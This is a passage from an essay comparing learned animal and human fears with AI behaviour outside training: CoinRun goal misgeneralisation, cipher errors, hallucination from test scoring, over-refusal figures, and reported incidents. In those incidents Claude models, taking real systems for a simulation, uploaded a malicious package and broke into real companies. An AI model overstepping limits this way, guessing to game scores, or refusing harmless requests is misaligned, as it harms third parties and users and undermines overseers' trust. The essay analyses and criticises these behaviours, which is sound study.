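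The effect has been hard to reproduce. Laura Luyten and Tom Beckers failed to find it in rats in 2017, although they followed the original procedure closely. In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (2020), Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues repeated Schiller's experiment with a plan registered in advance and found no lasting benefit from the reminder.

Some variations look more promising. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice that had learned a fear a month earlier spent five minutes in an unfamiliar open space two hours before the reminder and extinction training. Their fear did not return with time, in a new context or after further shocks. The main comparison had only nine or ten mice per group, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a treatment on it.

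Tests like these matter because a dormant fear looks the same as one that is permanently gone. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* explains that a change of context should bring back an extinguished memory but not one that the treatment has disrupted. Even so, a fear that fails to return in a few tests might still return in another.

### What a cure reveals

Successful treatment doesn't show that the original fear was unreasonable. A rat that was shocked was right to be afraid, and it too loses its fear when the shocks stop. A relapse also doesn't show that the patient had good reason to be afraid all along, since fear may return only because the place has changed or time has passed.

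If the woman lost her terror after a few afternoons with calm dogs, that would show her fear could respond to evidence, and it would be harder to argue that her brain couldn't follow a better rule.

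## Artificial agents outside their training environment

Engineers choose the conditions in which a machine learns and keep at least a partial record of them. They can change one condition and train the machine again, whereas nobody can rerun the woman's childhood without the bite. They can also test identical copies in different surroundings. This lets them check, in machines, the kind of claim about past environments that remains speculative for starlings and pronghorns.

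### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The layout changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

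The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

During training, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the reward favoured neither. Running right was apparently easier to learn. Such rules may produce different results only in a new environment, as Houston and colleagues pointed out about animals.

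An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may have come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it in the test. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin 55 per cent of the time, it would miss only 0.9 per cent of all the coins in this training (0.02 × 0.45). A loss of about that size was enough to change the agents' behaviour in the test. A separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

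Slightly varying the training environment doesn't always stop an agent from relying on a pattern in it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents still relied on the corner when the cheese's position had varied a little during training, and stopped doing so only when it had varied a lot.

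In another game, agents used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the agents later had twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting every key had been a good rule in training because keys were scarce.

Sometimes an agent's past environment doesn't determine what it should do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went to the gem. Nothing in its training made colour a better guide than shape, so neither choice would have been more rational relative to its past.

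### Judging the CoinRun agent

One can judge the CoinRun agent by the reward it received in training, by the goal it now appears to have, or by what its designers intended.

| Standard | Running right in training | Running right in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the training levels | Succeeds | Not applicable |
| Apparent goal of reaching the right-hand end | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Designers' intention that it collect the coin | Succeeds | Often fails |

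In the training levels, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, and no rule earned more. Someone who defends old responses by their fit to the past would use the first standard, and by that standard both agents are rational. It gives no reason to prefer the agent that still works outside those levels.

The second standard can be too generous. If we infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, we will usually find that it pursues that goal well, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that many other goals would fit the behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues ruled out one alternative, that the agent wanted to reach the wall next to which the coin had always been. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

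The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The critic seemed to have learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right. The agent as a whole may therefore not have a single goal.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether such behaviour counts as goal-directed. They compared the probability of an agent's route if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following a fixed set of moves. In a small grid, an agent that headed for the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised a route, and got lost when it started somewhere else, had a probability of about 7 per cent. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, neither would normally count as an agent after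 training.

### A completely known past

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled a machine's past even more fully by writing everything it learned from. They trained small language models, which learn to continue a piece of text, on 9 million written games. In a typical game, the player faces a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80 per cent of the time. But some locks have changed, and on those the key never works and the hammer does. The player can only find out which kind of lock it faces by trying.

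If 5 per cent of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after *k* failures with the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

which is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. With one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability *π* and the key with probability 0.8(1 − *π*), so the hammer is better once *π* exceeds about 44 per cent. The player should switch after the second failure.

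The models first learned to imitate a player who hedged, switching to the hammer with probability *π*. They copied this player almost exactly, choosing the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Copying the player predicted the games very well, but it was not the best way to win them. After two failures, always using the hammer would win 57 per cent of the time, while using it 57 per cent of the time would win only 47 per cent.

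Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then rewarded the models for winning, and the models hedged less and won more. Their use of the hammer fell to 10 per cent after one failure and rose to 77 per cent after two. So even though the models' past is completely known, whether their original hedging was rational depends on whether one judges it by the task of predicting the games or the later task of winning them.

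When the games had rarely shown a player switching in time, the same training made the models even less likely to try the hammer. If the hammer appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer of the decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. The models hardly ever used the hammer, so they had few successes to learn from, while the key kept earning rewards. This resembles the hot stove effect. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch, because the hammer had more chances to succeed.

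### Language models and unlikely sentences

Commercial language models learn from far more text than anyone could write for an experiment, and outsiders rarely know exactly what it contains. But they do know the main task in the models' early training, which is to predict the next word of text, much of it from the internet. This task is also known as autoregression.

Language models are trained to predict the next word, and in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this to predict where the models would go wrong. They expected more errors when a task was rare on the internet or when the correct answer was an unlikely sequence of words, even if the task had a single correct answer that anyone could find by following a rule.

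One such task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide puzzle solutions. A shift of 2 is no more complicated, but about 60 times rarer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that this makes it possible to separate a task's difficulty from its frequency. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was much better at decoding the common shift than the rare one.

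GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the message was. With the common shift, it decoded 51 per cent of likely sentences correctly, but only 13 per cent of unlikely word sequences. In one test, the correct answer contained the odd phrase "Copyright Users", but GPT-4 wrote "Prophetic Users".

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A system that predicts text should prefer the output that maximises

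$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first term measures how well the output fits the coded message, and the second how common the output is in general. If the system knew the cipher perfectly, only the correct answer would fit and the second term wouldn't matter. But suppose it is a little unsure of the cipher, so that the correct answer fits only 20 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the odds favour it by five to one. Choosing the more common output despite its worse fit would usually be right for messages drawn from ordinary text, but McCoy and colleagues had deliberately chosen messages unlike ordinary text.

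A language model decoding a cipher can err by favouring sentences that people write often. This error has been compared to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which was useful when these foods were scarce. The comparison explains the error but does not justify it. The user asked for the decoded message, and how common a sentence is should not affect the answer, at least when the model can apply the cipher's rule.

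The evidence for this explanation is good but less direct than in CoinRun. McCoy and colleagues predicted differences that would not be expected from the difficulty of the tasks alone, but they couldn't retrain GPT-4 on text in which a shift of 2 was common.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a later model that OpenAI had also trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. The model did much better than earlier ones on rare tasks, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

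On easy tasks, o1-preview did about as well with rare versions as with common ones, but on harder tasks it did worse with the rare versions. For example, when every word in a list began with the same letter, the model was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but it used far more text to work them out than it did with first letters. The newer training seems to have weakened the effects of the older training without removing them.

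*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that a new way of writing instructions for language models improved their decoding most on uncommon shifts, which suggests that rarity still handicapped the models in that study. Much stronger models have since appeared, so none of these percentages should be taken as a measure of current models' abilities.

### Guessing on tests

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

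Part of their explanation concerns the text models learn from. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has hardly seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

That explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it fails to admit this after later training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

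$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

and abstaining has an expected score of 0. Even a random date, with a chance of 1 in 365, is better than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

They propose telling models that an answer is worth giving only above a stated level of confidence *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The expected score for answering is then

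$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a guess with an even chance of being right has an expected score of −4. The model should say that it doesn't know.

Guessing has a different origin from running past the coin. In CoinRun, the designers rewarded reaching the coin, as they intended, but their training levels didn't distinguish this from running to the end of the level. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the tests for language models reward confident guesses, which developers don't want. Guessing is then optimal for the score even if nothing has changed since training.

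Guessing provably raises scores on these tests, but this does not show that the tests made any particular model guess. The tests could influence a model that was never trained on them if its developers preferred training methods that produce high scores, but this influence would have to be measured. Researchers could test the effect of scoring rules directly by training two copies of a model under different rules and comparing how often they guess.

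Whatever caused DeepSeek-V3 to guess, its instructions were to answer only if it knew. On the present-standpoint view, past tests that rewarded guessing give it no reason to ignore those instructions.

### Refusing harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models sometimes also refuse safe ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as denying a request that sounds harmful but is benign. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. It might have learned an aversion to the word, much as the woman learned an aversion to dogs.

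Caution could also produce such refusals. If helping with a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one, most of a cautious model's refusals may be false alarms, as with a smoke detector. But a cautious model should comply once it has enough information to see that a request is safe, while a model with a fixed aversion should keep refusing because of the alarming word.

How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, which refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, an established test collection, but 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Developers may have reduced such refusals mainly for the kinds of request in the older tests, just as a patient treated for a fear may lose it only in the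 clinic.

Models that listen to speech can refuse harmless requests more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports average over-refusal rates as high as 66 per cent, for Gemini-2.5. The rates fell for every model when researchers added a written description of the background, which fits caution under limited information better than a fixed aversion.

Some published scores count justified and unjustified refusals together. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 11 and Hermes 4 a 57 on a test where higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals. The requests came from categories that leading models usually refuse, so GPT-5's low score does not show that it tends to refuse harmless ones.

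Sometimes a separate program blocks a request before the model can refuse it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 per cent of another set of harmless requests, and a program that screens requests blocked a further 17.4 per cent. Almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the screening program, and nothing the model had learned explains those refusals.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training that rewards models for answering harmless requests helpfully and for not refusing them. This resembles exposure therapy, but it can work only if the model sometimes answers, because a model that always refused would produce no successful answers to reward. None of these measurements traces a refusal back to a model's training, so learned aversion is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

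### Real systems taken for a simulation

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The company examined these cases further and added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computers. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet.

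In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation, but now considers that reasoning biased.

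Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps. This comparison is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the copies hadn't been through the whole test. An agent with good reason to think it is in a simulation should interpret ambiguous signs differently from one that sees them without any earlier context.

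Other results are harder to defend as rational. Anthropic inserted stronger evidence that the internet was real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When Anthropic asked for the probability that a target was real, the model answered 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent.

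Even a 5 per cent chance of harming a real company would have been too great a risk if that harm was 100 times worse than abandoning an exercise. The model's error was to miss a real danger, whereas a smoke detector's usual error is a false alarm. The model stopped using its original route when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, but in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

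A history of simulated training could justify some initial doubt that an environment is real, but not ignoring steadily accumulating evidence that it is. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, and that models "may be biased towards concluding they are in one" when they are uncertain. Suppose a model had reason to think that only 1 environment in 1,000 was real. Three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one, would raise the probability that the current environment was real to about one half.

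The assessment does not attribute the incidents to that history, and Anthropic found no single root cause in the training. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that its surroundings were simulated, but this became less common as training continued. That history would also not explain every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 treated its targets as part of the exercise but never described them as simulated.

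Anthropic has better evidence about the effect of leaving out some training. It had prepared training environments that taught models to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding them for accepting that a task was impossible. It removed these from the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now thinks that this "likely did contribute" to the model's unusually bad behaviour. To test their effect, Anthropic trained a copy of the model, taken from midway through training, on a wider range of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

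Nobody can make this kind of comparison with the woman, although it relied on simulated scenarios and on another model for scoring. It suggests that different training would have reduced the bias, but it doesn't establish that training in simulations created the bias, just as using calm dogs to cure someone's fear of dogs doesn't establish that a dog caused the fear.

### Credit and the analogy with evolution

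If running right was a good rule in the training levels, the credit seems to belong to the training that found it, so calling the CoinRun agent rational for following it would be a locus shift. The models that faced the locked chest have a stronger claim to credit because they responded to each new failure during the game, although training gave them their starting estimate and their way of revising it. People didn't design their own brains either, and we still give them credit for using evidence well.

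The same test counts against Mythos 5. Its copies could recognise most of the evidence when they saw it on its own, so the model had at least some ability to tell a real system from a simulated one. Its reasoning was still poor, even though its training may help explain why it failed to use that ability and its developers share responsibility for that training.

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to human evolution. Selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. In both cases, a process that rewards one result can produce an agent that pursues something else that used to accompany that result. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they pursue a substitute, so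 this needn't be a defect in the process.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Training repeatedly adjusts a single system, so one process can have the effects that ancestry and experience with the dog each had on the woman. CoinRun therefore supports the general claim that agents can acquire the wrong goal when two things always occur together, but it is poor evidence about how any particular animal acquired its habits.

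Unlike a warbler that feeds a cuckoo, an artificial agent also has designers. If it runs past the coin, it has failed to do what they wanted, even if it did everything that their training rewarded.
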